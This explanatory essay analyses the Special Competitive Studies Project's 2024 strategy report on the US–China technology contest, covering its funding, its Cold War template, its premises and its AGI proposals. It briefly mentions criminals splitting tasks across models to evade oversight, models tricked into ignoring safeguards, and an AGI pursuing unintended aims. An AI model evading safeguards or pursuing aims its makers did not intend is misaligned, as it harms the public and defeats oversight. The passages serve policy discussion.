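# "Vision for Competitiveness" (2024): the Special Competitive Studies Project's strategy for the technology contest with China

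## Who wrote the report and how it is built

*Vision for Competitiveness* (2024), subtitled *Mid-Decade Opportunities for Strategic Victory*, is a 78-page strategy paper by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank in Arlington, Virginia. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded SCSP and chairs it. SCSP argues that the United States is in an existential contest with China, that technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), will decide it, and that success between 2025 and 2030 is critical. It asks Washington to mobilise the technology, economies and armed forces of the United States and its allies. It proposes national programmes in six technologies, more federal money for research, changes to the military and the intelligence agencies, and trade rules that favour democracies over China.

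### From a government commission to a private foundation

SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created in 2018. Schmidt chaired it, Robert Work was his co-chair and Ylli Bajraktari ran the staff. The commission closed at the beginning of October 2021, and Schmidt announced SCSP on October 5. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation* that the team behind the commission's 756-page report would continue with Schmidt's own money. In the preface to SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), Schmidt and Bajraktari explained that they carried on because the commission had left work unfinished, since AI was only one of several technologies with a claim to strategic importance.

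SCSP took as its model the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956. He hired Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, to direct it. Its panels drew on industry, universities and government, and their papers later became the book *Prospect for America*. The report on military policy came out early, soon after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and President Eisenhower took up many of its proposals in January 1958, including an arms build-up. SCSP would presumably like to repeat that precedent of a privately funded study changing national policy. Kissinger endorsed SCSP in its launch announcement, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), and wrote the letter that opens its 2022 report. He died in November 2023, and the 2024 report begins with a tribute to him.

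The board had six members in 2024. Schmidt had led the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board as well as NSCAI. Work had been deputy secretary of defense, Michèle Flournoy undersecretary of defense for policy, and Nadia Schadlow deputy national security adviser for strategy. William "Mac" Thornberry had chaired the House Armed Services Committee. Bajraktari, SCSP's president, had joined the Defense Department in 2010 and later served as chief of staff to the national security adviser H. R. McMaster, according to Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war*. SCSP fairly calls the board bipartisan, but its members differ more in party than in profession. Five of the six made their names in defence and security policy, and Schmidt came to the field from Google.

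### Schmidt's money and his investments

SCSP is a private foundation and a subsidiary of another, the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. Goldman reports that in June 2025 Eric Schmidt was still SCSP's chair and major funder. Critics object that he also invests in the kind of company that benefits when the government follows advice like SCSP's.

Most of the reporting concerns Schmidt's years at NSCAI. In 2022 CNBC reviewed investment records and found that he had made a handful of direct investments in AI start-ups while he chaired the commission, according to a version of the story on the site Newsio. Scoop's *Eric Schmidt*, an opinion column, quotes Walter Shaub, an ethics fellow at the watchdog Project on Government Oversight, as calling this "absolutely a conflict of interest". Counts that include venture funds are much higher. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt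 Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* reports at least 57 investments by Schmidt's funds and others in which he has a stake. CNBC found no indication that he had broken an ethics rule or a law. It also pointed out that NSCAI was by design made up of industry insiders, including senior people from Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft.

The privacy group EPIC objects to the lack of financial disclosure. Schmidt's statement of financial conflicts for the commission ran to 38 pages, far longer than his colleagues', and the government withheld all of it when it released records. EPIC describes SCSP as a "privatized version" of the commission. The 2024 report lists the board by name but includes no statement of anyone's financial interests.

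Other critics look at what else Schmidt did during and after NSCAI. The watchdog Tech Transparency Project examined White House meeting records, lobbying disclosures and campaign finance data for *Working the Refs*. It concluded that he and his associates played a major part in shaping the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip-making, and that his network of investments could benefit directly. SCSP's own 2022 report drew similar criticism in the trade publication EE Times, which quoted the government-ethics scholar John Pelissero, according to Santa Clara University's *Ex-Google CEO Criticized After Release of China Report*. At SCSP's 2025 technology fair, Schmidt said he wanted "a small amount of the government's money" to go to American makers of drone swarms, many of which were exhibiting there. Goldman does not say whether Schmidt has a stake in any of them.

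Schmidt has also been accused of inconsistency. The watchdog found in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry While Warning U.S* that his private foundation put $17 million into an investment fund in 2019, while he was publicly warning about Chinese AI. Quartz identifies the money's destination as Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group with AI companies in its portfolio. The investment is awkward for Schmidt, but it fits poorly with the theory that his advice follows his holdings, since the policies he recommends would tend to reduce the value of a stake in Chinese AI.

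No reply from Schmidt or SCSP to these criticisms was found, though one may exist. A conflict of interest makes SCSP's word alone weak evidence for spending public money on AI, chips or drones, but it doesn't show that the advice is wrong. Schmidt may both invest in AI and urge the government to back it because he expects the technology to matter enormously.

### From describing defeat to describing victory

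SCSP's first large report came out in September 2022, after 26 panel meetings with more than 225 experts. Its seven chapters cover innovation, the economy, AI governance, foreign policy, defence, intelligence and the technologies themselves. A scenario headed "What Does Losing Look Like?" describes a future in which China captures most of the value of the next wave of technology and uses other countries' dependence on its networks as political leverage. China's model of a censored, state-controlled internet spreads, its hackers have ongoing access to foreign power grids and ports, and it annexes Taiwan.

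The authors explained their thinking to reporters on the day of publication, in a briefing transcribed as the Project for Media and National Security's *AI and National Security Report* (2022). Bajraktari named three battlegrounds: AI, chips and 5G, the mobile network standard. In 5G, the Chinese firm Huawei had pulled so far ahead of Western suppliers that the United States had to ban its equipment, and he said the report's "bumper sticker" was not to be "5G'd again". He also explained why the report treats 2025 to 2030 as the decisive years. China's industrial plan bears the date 2025, its target for world leadership in AI is 2030, and American planners worry about Taiwan in the same period. That left Washington one budget cycle to prepare. The dates are a reasonable guide to Beijing's aims, but a much weaker guide to when, or whether, it will achieve them.

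OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by May 2024 money had poured into AI and the chips that run it. Russia had already invaded Ukraine when the first report appeared, but SCSP was alarmed that China, Iran and North Korea were helping Russia keep the war going. Iran had also attacked Israel directly, and its allies in Yemen were threatening ships in the Red Sea. SCSP grouped Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as an "Axis of Disruptors", a tacit coalition against the American-led order.

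The tone also changed. In SCSP's press release, *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases A Vision for Competitiveness*, Bajraktari summed up the new message as "strategic confidence", and the 2024 report has a section on what winning looks like. Democracies would be the most prosperous societies and the home of new industries, with secure supply chains, technology that deters attack, and an internet that stays open. This is less useful than the description of defeat, because SCSP gives no test for whether malicious hacking has retreated to "the dark corners of the Internet" or for how much prosperity would count as victory, whereas anyone can tell whether China has annexed Taiwan.

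### The Cold War template

SCSP describes the 2024 report as "modeled after" NSC-68, one of the founding documents of American Cold War strategy. NSC-68 was a top-secret paper for President Truman's National Security Council, dated April 1950. A committee under Paul Nitze, the State Department's director of policy planning, wrote it in response to the first Soviet atomic test and the Communist victory in China, both in 1949. Some officials favoured détente with Moscow, while others wanted containment or something more confrontational. Nitze's committee described a world split between two irreconcilable ideologies, with a Soviet Union bent on domination, and called for a military build-up and global containment. Secretary of State Dean Acheson later wrote that the purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" so that the president could decide and others would carry out the decision.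 The paper stayed secret for 25 years, until Kissinger declassified it.

SCSP kept much of NSC-68's structure. NSC-68 has chapters on the background of the present crisis, the fundamental purpose of the United States and the fundamental design of the Kremlin. "Vision for Competitiveness" has nearly the same headings, except that an annex covers the "fundamental designs" of Beijing, Moscow, Tehran and Pyongyang. NSC-68 and "Vision for Competitiveness" then set out the courses of action open to the country, examine their political, economic and military aspects, and settle on a build-up of the free world's strength. SCSP adds technology to those aspects. Its three courses are the present policy, isolation and mobilisation, and it leaves out war, which NSC-68 considered and rejected.

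"Vision for Competitiveness" resembles NSC-68 but lacks its official standing. Truman asked for NSC-68, and people who worked for him wrote it. SCSP wrote its report on its own initiative and published it for whoever would be in office from 2025.

### Three pillars and six technologies

SCSP calls its plan a "Blueprint for Strategic Victory" and divides it into three pillars. The innovation pillar takes its title from *Science: The Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report in which Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, argued that the government should keep funding science in peacetime. SCSP wants federal research spending to rise from 0.73 percent of GDP in 2022 to 1 percent by 2030. It also wants a White House council to coordinate technology policy, regulation that concentrates on the uses of AI with large consequences for society, and "moonshots", national programmes that each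 have one ambitious technical goal and a manager accountable for the result. The security pillar covers foreign policy, the armed forces, intelligence and alliances, and the economic pillar covers manufacturing, trade and the workforce.

The moonshots belong to six general-purpose technologies, which, like steam power, have uses across most of an economy. SCSP argues that a lead in AI is "necessary but insufficient", because progress in each of the six helps the others. AI needs chips and electricity, for instance, and helps engineers design chips and control fusion reactors.

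| Technology | Why SCSP includes it | Programme it proposes |
|---|---|---|
| AI | It speeds up progress in the other five | A task force on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do virtually any task |
| Biotechnology | Faster and cheaper drugs, foods and chemicals, but also easier bioweapons | "Medshield", a standing defence against disease outbreaks |
| Advanced networks | Vehicles, robots and factories depend on fast data, and China won the 5G round | Networks that send data by laser, without cables |
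| Computing power | Demand from AI is growing faster than chips improve | Machines that combine several kinds of computing |
| Energy | Every other technology needs power | Fusion pilot plants on the grid within a decade |
| Advanced manufacturing | China dominates production | Several hundred highly automated factories |

For AI, SCSP proposes a group that would write a strategy, whereas the other five rows each list something to build. SCSP's press release goes further than the report here by listing "Artificial General Intelligence" itself as the first of the six technologies.

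The economic proposals start from China's share of world output in advanced industries, which rose from 3 percent in 1998 to 25 percent in 2020 by the estimate SCSP cites. To rebuild American production, SCSP would put more money into existing federal manufacturing programmes and use public funds to share the risk of private investment in factories. It sets a national goal of 500 factories in the innovation chapter but suggests 1,000 in the economic chapter, without explaining the difference. SCSP also proposes trade agreements on particular sectors with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and a wider "GATT 3.0", named after the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, which would lower barriers among market economies and raise them against countries that break the rules. It wants export controls to cover whole sectors or countries, so that buyers cannot exploit gaps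 between lists of products. It cites a count in which the share of top AI researchers working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent between 2019 and 2022, while China's rose from 11 to 28. In response, it proposes more visas for skilled immigrants, AI teaching in public schools and colleges, a national apprenticeship network and a commission on the future of work modelled on NSCAI.

SCSP writes that the times "demand a grand strategy", but adds a page later that the report is "a technology-first vision" rather than an all-encompassing strategy. This disclaimer matters because the proposals extend well beyond technology, into alliances, trade law and the organisation of the armed forces, and the report neither estimates their total cost nor ranks them by priority.

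## Why the report says America must win a technology contest with China

SCSP does not set out its case as a formal argument, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. China is the strongest member of an "Axis of Disruptors" that threatens the American-led order.
2. Innovation power, a country's ability to invent, adopt and adapt new technology, decides who prevails.
3. America's rivals will strive to reach AGI first, and the years from 2025 to 2030 are critical.
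4. The present course will fail, and so would isolation.

SCSP therefore concludes that the United States must mobilise the free world's technological, economic and military strength. The claim that the four governments help one another has held up better than the claim that they are racing for AGI. The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that Washington has only three options.

### What counts as winning

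SCSP's chapter *What Does Winning Look Like?* describes losing as the Chinese dominance that SCSP laid out in 2022, in which authoritarianism becomes the leading ideology, American forces lose their technological edge, and the United States can no longer rely on its supply of chips. Winning is roughly the reverse, with states that try to weaken the international order also "decisively contained". SCSP calls success in technology the sine qua non of victory, which means it is necessary for winning but does not guarantee it.

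The United States might go for decades without either winning or losing the contest. By SCSP's own account, in 2024 the country led in AI and vaccines and had achieved the first fusion ignition, but had fallen behind in 5G, electric vehicle batteries, hypersonic missiles and commercial drones. SCSP has to explain why this mixed position can't last, and its main reason is the behaviour of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

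### The Axis of Disruptors

SCSP says that China and the other three all want to weaken democratic alliances, get round sanctions and promote authoritarian government, and that they make small gains that stop just short of provoking a full American response. It calls this an "existential" challenge. It doesn't say that Beijing commands the other three, and it describes the grouping as "a marriage of convenience" whose members distrust one another too much to form alliances.

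Both descriptions can be true if the threat is to the international order rather than to the survival of the United States. Through opportunism and bad luck, four governments pursuing their own ends could start crises in Europe, the Middle East and Asia at the same time, even without any loyalty to one another. SCSP fears that American forces would then be overpowered. Still, "existential" suggests an enemy with a common aim, and the annex on the four governments doesn't describe one. Only China wants to lead the world in every domain. Russia wants its old influence and some parity with the United States, Iran wants to dominate its region, and North Korea wants to keep the Kim family in power. SCSP even notes that Russia keeps its nuclear arsenal partly to deter China.

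The wars since 2024 support the milder description. The disruptors will sell or lend each other a great deal, but none of them went to war with the United States for another's sake. In Ukraine, the four governments went further than SCSP expected. Russia and North Korea signed a mutual-defence treaty in June 2024, a month after the report came out, and that autumn North Korea sent more than 10,000 soldiers to fight Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region. (China and North Korea have had a mutual-defence treaty since 1961, so SCSP was wrong about formal alliances from the start.) But Iran's treaty with Russia, signed in January 2025, does not oblige either country to defend the other. When Israel and then the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, Russia, China and North Korea condemned the attacks and stayed out of the fighting.

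The disruptors' partnership is one of convenience, so it can break up. SCSP says that Washington may have to confront them "either as a group or individually", but using a single name for all four makes it easy to overlook the chance of dividing them.

### Innovation power and the diffusion objection

The term "innovation power" comes from a 2023 essay by Schmidt in *Foreign Affairs*. SCSP thinks democracies have an advantage in innovation power because it rests on the freedom to think, research, experiment and associate. SCSP also thinks innovation power will provide "the decisive edge" now that rivals can contest American military and diplomatic power. As evidence that this edge is in danger, SCSP cites China's growing shares of advanced-industry output (25 percent by 2020) and top AI researchers (28 percent by 2022).

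The output figure is weak evidence for this premise because it measures production, not invention. SCSP attributes much of China's rise to subsidies, forced technology transfer and the theft of intellectual property. It also says that most of America's losses, in 5G and batteries for example, came from a lack of resources, organisation and policy rather than "a lack of imagination or invention". If so, a country can invent well and still fall behind. The talent figure is more relevant because it shows where the top fifth of AI researchers work.

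Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has developed this objection into a theory. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies change the balance of power by spreading through the whole economy over decades, and that the country that spreads them best gains more than the country that invents them. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook the other powers because it had many ordinary mechanical engineers who could use new machine tools across industry. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it fell short because computers spread more widely through the American economy. He thinks China today is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so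 counts of patents, papers and top researchers exaggerate its strength.

SCSP partly agrees with Ding. It calls diffusion "the key driver of long-term productivity growth", and it wants help for small manufacturers that are slow to adopt new machines, as well as its plans for schools and apprenticeships. Schmidt's definition of innovation power also includes adoption. SCSP and Ding disagree mostly about priorities. SCSP's most prominent programmes, the moonshots, focus on the frontier of each technology, whereas Ding would spend more on training large numbers of average engineers.

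One good reply to Ding is that being early can matter more in war than in the economy. SCSP points out that American leads in nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and in stealth and precision weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, offset larger Soviet forces, and stealth did not have to spread through the economy first. Another good reply is that China may be getting better at diffusion. Kyle Chan, a fellow of the Brookings Institution, told the House of Representatives' committee on China that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the robot maker Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. These are signs that the technology is widely available, but it is too early to see whether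 it makes Chinese industry more productive.

### Whether China is racing for AGI

SCSP writes that other nations "will undoubtedly strive to be the first to achieve" AGI but gives no source. The closest it comes to evidence is citing China's 2017 national AI plan for a phrase about the "commanding heights" of technology. The report's annex on Beijing's aims lists AI among several fields in which China is strong but does not mention AGI.

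Chan cites the same 2017 plan to support nearly the opposite conclusion. He told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI in manufacturing, health care, science, education and government, and a newer programme called "AI Plus" has the same purpose. The spending is consistent with this. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Beijing does have something like a Manhattan Project for making its own chips.

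But Chan has stronger evidence of what China is doing than of what it wants. He attributes its approach partly to a shortage of chips and capital, and a government short of both may say it isn't interested in a race. He also notes that some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about trying to achieve AGI. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University argue that China is pursuing AGI by another route, in which AI learns from being built into the physical and social life of a whole city. If they are right, some of what Chan counts as adoption is also research towards AGI. Chan's reading seems better supported as an account of state policy, but "undoubtedly" is much too strong for either view.

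Chinese companies are close behind American ones. In April 2026, Chan put their best models "several months or more" behind the American frontier. The gap was still months in late 2026, and the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were Chinese. So even if China has no wish to be first, it could probably follow soon after an American breakthrough. If AGI arrives at one moment and gives its owner an overwhelming advantage, a lead of a few months could decide the contest. But SCSP itself expects cumulative progress and says there may be no single development that produces AGI, which would make being first less decisive.

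The dates have a similar problem. The 2024 report asserts that success in those years is critical but doesn't argue for it. Bajraktari's reasons in 2022 were Beijing's own targets and American worries about Taiwan. China's plans do point to 2030, by which time, according to Chan, Beijing hopes to lead in every major part of the chip industry. But SCSP also treats China's troubles as a reason for urgency. It describes a property crisis, a shrinking population and high youth unemployment, and warns that this squeeze could make Beijing "even more aggressive abroad". Because SCSP sees danger in both China's success and its struggles, it is hard to say what evidence would persuade it that America has time. The report also understates the American lead. Its text says the American economy is "more than a third" ahead of China's, but the figures in its footnote put the lead at about 55 percent in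 2023.

NSC-68 also had a deadline. It warned of a "disastrous situation" that might arise in 1954, once the Soviet Union had enough atomic bombs. The Soviet Union did not attack that year. Admirers of NSC-68 can say that the American build-up prevented an attack, but there is no way to test that claim.

### Three courses of action

SCSP reaches mobilisation by ruling out the alternatives, as NSC-68 did.

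| Course | National Security Council's *NSC-68*, 1950 | SCSP, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Present policy | Leads to gradual withdrawal under Soviet pressure | Fails to hold back the disruptors and strengthens isolationists at home |
| Isolation | The Soviet Union dominates Eurasia, and America must give in or fight alone | A power vacuum, higher prices and a costly return later |
| War | Considered and dismissed | Not considered |
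| Build-up | Recommended | Recommended, with technology at the centre |

SCSP is fair to the present course, which it dates from 2017 and credits to both the Trump and Biden administrations. It praises closer ties with Japan, South Korea, Australia and India, a stronger NATO, the screening of Chinese investment and new money for chips. But it complains that none of this deterred Russia from invading Ukraine or Iran from attacking Israel. It also fears that failures abroad will persuade Americans to withdraw, causing more failures. Yet most of what SCSP proposes, including more research money, closer alliances and tighter export controls, is the present course with larger budgets. NSC-68 more openly describes its preferred course as a "more rapid" build-up than current policy provided for.

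SCSP makes a persuasive case against complete isolation. It expects that without American protection Japan and South Korea would be tempted to build nuclear weapons, and that Taiwan could hardly survive as a democracy. It adds that imports came to 14 percent of American GDP in 2022 and that many of the goods would be hard to replace. These arguments are much weaker against a partial withdrawal, in which Washington keeps its commitments in Asia and leaves Europe to pay for most of its own defence. SCSP does not discuss that option.

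The report reasonably leaves out a deliberate war with China, since hardly anyone recommends one, but a build-up might cause a war nobody chose. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, one country arms to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. While drafting NSC-68, its lead author, Paul Nitze, brought in consultants who raised versions of this worry, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, according to the chapter *NSC-68* in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. Nitze was unmoved because he believed that American weakness had provoked Japan in 1941. SCSP takes his side in a single sentence that calls "the constant red-teaming of risks of escalation" counterproductive, which is a thin answer when the rival has nuclear weapons.

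### Kennan's dissent and the Cold War comparison

The argument by elimination also leaves out competition with negotiated limits, in which the United States keeps competing but agrees with Beijing on some things that neither will do. NSC-68 considered negotiation at length and concluded that it was "not a possible separate course of action". It argued that Moscow could keep secrets, ignore public opinion and make offers without consulting allies, and that it would sign only agreements it expected to break with impunity. It also argued that before a build-up, talks would reflect American weakness and an offer of a general settlement could be "only a tactic" for winning public support.

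George Kennan, who had devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union and preceded Nitze at the State Department, disagreed with the whole approach. *The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument* (1998), a conference paper that openly takes his side, quotes a memorandum he wrote in February 1950, before Nitze's committee had finished. Kennan saw little reason to think the Cold War had taken "some drastic turn to our disadvantage". He wrote that the Soviet bomb added nothing fundamental and that Moscow would find it hard to control the Chinese Communists. He thought the danger was mainly political, and that the best response was to show that free societies worked, through measures worth taking even without a Communist threat. The memorandum never reached Acheson, the secretary of state. According to the book *The Wise Men*, as cited by the libertarian Future of Freedom Foundation, Kennan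 was "dead set" against NSC-68.

Later events partly supported each side. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, which seemed to confirm Nitze's warnings. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, Truman had proposed a defence budget of $13 billion for the following fiscal year, but the country spent $58 billion, and historians still argue over whether NSC-68 exaggerated the threat. Kennan, however, was right about China, which had broken with Moscow by the early 1960s. That split is a reason for caution about grouping four governments that distrust one another under one name.

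Kennan's memorandum also suggests asking which of SCSP's proposals would be worthwhile if China were no threat at all. Better schools, more research and more visas for skilled workers would be, so they don't depend on the four premises. A policy of containing China does depend on them, and the Cold War comparison is weakest here. SCSP admits that China is far more integrated into the world economy than the Soviet Union was, and Nitze never had to plan for cutting off such a large supplier. By an estimate SCSP commissioned, the United States and its allies buy $1 trillion of strategically critical goods a year from China and countries in its orbit, out of $5 trillion worldwide.

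NSC-68 is also a model of persuasion. Nitze said in 1953 that his team had in mind about $50 billion a year for security but left the figure out because, with it, "we never would have gotten the concurrences", as *NSC-68* reports. SCSP gives no total cost either, though perhaps for a different reason. A reader of either paper therefore has to accept the threat before learning the total cost of the response.

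### Talking to Beijing

Limited agreements with China are possible. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the month SCSP published its report. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 and agreed to a trade truce, due to run until November 2026, which set no limits on AI. China suspended its newest export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and the United States lowered some tariffs. The two leaders also planned to visit each other's countries in 2026.

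Chan told Congress in April 2026 that the United States and China should consider common safety protocols for AI and a channel for reporting suspicious use. A criminal or terrorist could split a task across American and Chinese models so that no single company sees the whole task, and Chinese models are easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards. Chan expects "a difficult uphill battle" because trust between the two countries is low.

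Hawks reply that talks reward Beijing. *No Substitute for Victory* (2024), an essay that SCSP cites in its chapter on trade, argues that the United States should win the competition and not merely manage it. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, a former chair of the House committee on China, write that the wish for calmer relations leads Washington to hold back while China goes on arming. Hawks can also point out that in December 2025, weeks after the truce, Trump said Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful AI chips to approved customers in China. Beijing gave up nothing by making its promise about nuclear weapons, and no outsider can check whether it is keeping that promise.

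These are good reasons not to offer China chips in exchange for talks, or to rely on promises that nobody can verify. They don't rule out agreements that serve both sides, such as one to warn each other when someone seems to be using AI to build a bioweapon. Washington and Moscow made such agreements while remaining rivals during the Cold War, banning most nuclear tests in 1963 and capping their missiles in 1972. Chan would keep export controls on advanced chips while the talks went on. SCSP could likewise have combined mobilisation with negotiated limits. Its "mix of diplomacy and coercion" leaves room for them, but its plan for AGI has Washington coordinating only with "like-minded" partners.

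## What the report proposes on advanced AI, computing power and energy

By late 2026 the US government had acted on some of SCSP's proposals. It had an AI task force, though with a different membership from the one SCSP proposed, and it had widened its controls on chips for China after first loosening them. Research spending had not moved towards SCSP's target. Fusion, SCSP's main energy programme, was still too far off to power the data centres that companies were already building.

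### Forecasts about AI agents

SCSP expected AI models to turn into agents, systems that act to achieve a goal set by a person. Agents would need some mix of goals, longer-term memory, and the ability to make plans and use tools such as web browsers. Memory would come partly from longer context windows, which let a model take in more material at once. SCSP gives the example of a model that uses a grammar manual in its prompt to learn to translate into a language about as well as a person who studied the same manual. Larger models that also learned by trial and error in the real world could eventually lead to AGI.

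This was a good forecast for May 2024, when most people knew AI as a chatbot. By late 2026 agents of this kind were in everyday use, especially for writing software.

SCSP also predicted that open-weight models would continue to trail the best proprietary ones because of the cost and technical difficulty of making them as large. In late 2026 they still trailed, but only by months. The best of them were Chinese, a possibility SCSP did not raise when it called open models an advantage of the American system. SCSP thought most countries would have to choose between using someone else's powerful closed model and having the freedom to build on a weaker open one. With so small a gap, a country that chooses an open model gives up less capability than SCSP assumed, and it may well choose a Chinese one.

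A forecast in one of the report's footnotes was wrong. SCSP expected developers' terms of service to forbid AI agents from different makers to interact, at least initially, because unstable interactions could be catastrophic. Instead, developers began building ways to connect them. Anthropic published a common standard for linking models to outside tools and data in November 2024, and in April 2025 Google announced one that lets agents from different companies exchange messages and divide up tasks. Some companies do resist outside agents, as Amazon did when it sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site, but that dispute is about access to a store rather than the safety risk that concerned SCSP. SCSP proposed no rule to apply if developers didn't restrict these interactions themselves.

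### A task force or a Manhattan Project

SCSP's AGI task force would bring together people from Congress, the executive branch, industry, universities and civil society to write a national strategy. They would start by assessing where the United States and its rivals stand, what AGI requires and what is holding it back. They would then plan for its effects on jobs, schools and society, propose policies for developing and using it, and set up a way to share research and standards with close allies. SCSP gives the task force no deadline or budget.

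In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went much further. A chapter of its annual report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defines as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defense secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. The chapter offers little support for a recommendation on this scale. Its key findings on AI cover chips, cloud computing, models and data, but don't mention AGI.

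Schmidt publicly opposed such a project four months later. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, argued that a crash programme would provoke China. Superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give its first owner such an advantage that rivals would act to prevent it. They would notice the giant data centres and try to sabotage them, at first by hacking and in the extreme by bombing. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare it to nuclear deterrence. They propose that Washington rely on it to discourage bids for dominance, keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists, and compete with China in chip-making and the use of AI.

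The nuclear comparison is weak. A missile launch is hard to mistake, but nobody knows what a training run close to producing superintelligence looks like from outside, and a government that bombs a data centre on a guess may start a war. The case against a crash programme doesn't depend on the comparison, though, because it assumes only that China would notice the project and feel threatened enough to act, which seems likely.

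SCSP's report is closer in spirit to the commission's proposal than to Schmidt's later paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*. It holds up the Manhattan Project as an example of national mobilisation and dismisses constant worry about escalation, the main subject of Schmidt's paper. The task force is compatible with either approach, since its members could decide while writing the strategy that a crash programme is a bad idea.

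### Whether to dwell on the risks

SCSP says that discussion of AGI should not "predominantly focus on the risks", because America's rivals want to reach the most advanced technology first. This is reasonable if it means that a task force should also study the benefits, but SCSP's reason doesn't support it. China's wish to lead makes speed more valuable to the United States, but it doesn't make AGI any safer. SCSP discusses misuse and disruption to jobs but says very little about the chance that an AGI would pursue aims its makers did not intend, which could harm the country that wins the race as badly as the one that loses.

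Safety researchers object that racing makes this kind of failure more likely. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman make this argument with a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precaution slows a team down, and the winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. A team that is far ahead can be careful and still win. When capabilities are close, each team has a reason to cut *s* to get ahead, and the danger grows with the number of teams and with how strongly each team wants to keep the others from winning.

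Nobody has a comfortable lead in AI, because China is only months behind the United States and the leading American companies are also racing one another. This weakens the argument for a large American lead that a supporter of SCSP could make from the same model. Such a lead would also help only if the leader used it to be more cautious, and playing down the risks makes that less likely. The model leaves out that some safety work makes AI more useful and so doesn't slow development, and that teams can agree on limits.

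As safeguards, SCSP proposes that agencies identify uses of AI that are highly consequential for society, whether good or bad, and adjust the rules in their own sectors, leaving most AI alone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop ways of identifying risk and bias, and all developers could use government-backed tools for testing security and protecting privacy. These measures suit ordinary products better than AGI. A system that can do virtually any task has no single use for an agency to classify, and some of the worst dangers, such as theft of the model or loss of control during testing, can arise before it goes on sale. SCSP leaves AGI policy to the task force.

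### What Washington did about advanced AI

The Trump administration at first adopted the parts of SCSP's advice aimed at competition. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised fewer rules, faster permits for data centres and exports of American AI to allies. The plan also told NIST to drop misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, whereas SCSP had called environmental, social and equity risks "critical to technology governance". In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which combines the Energy Department's supercomputers and data with AI models. His order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to speed up science, not to build AGI.

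In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", the closest equivalent to the task force SCSP proposed. Despite its name, the force deals with AI in general, because Trump had just signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head it, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Its other leaders include senior officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). Xinhua also reports that the force will deal with AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, whereas SCSP would have given outsiders seats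 in the group.

Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force had adopted its charter by mid-October. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), so its findings are due early in 2027. Its subject is similar to SCSP's, but its schedule is much tighter than a strategy for jobs, schools, law and alliances would need.

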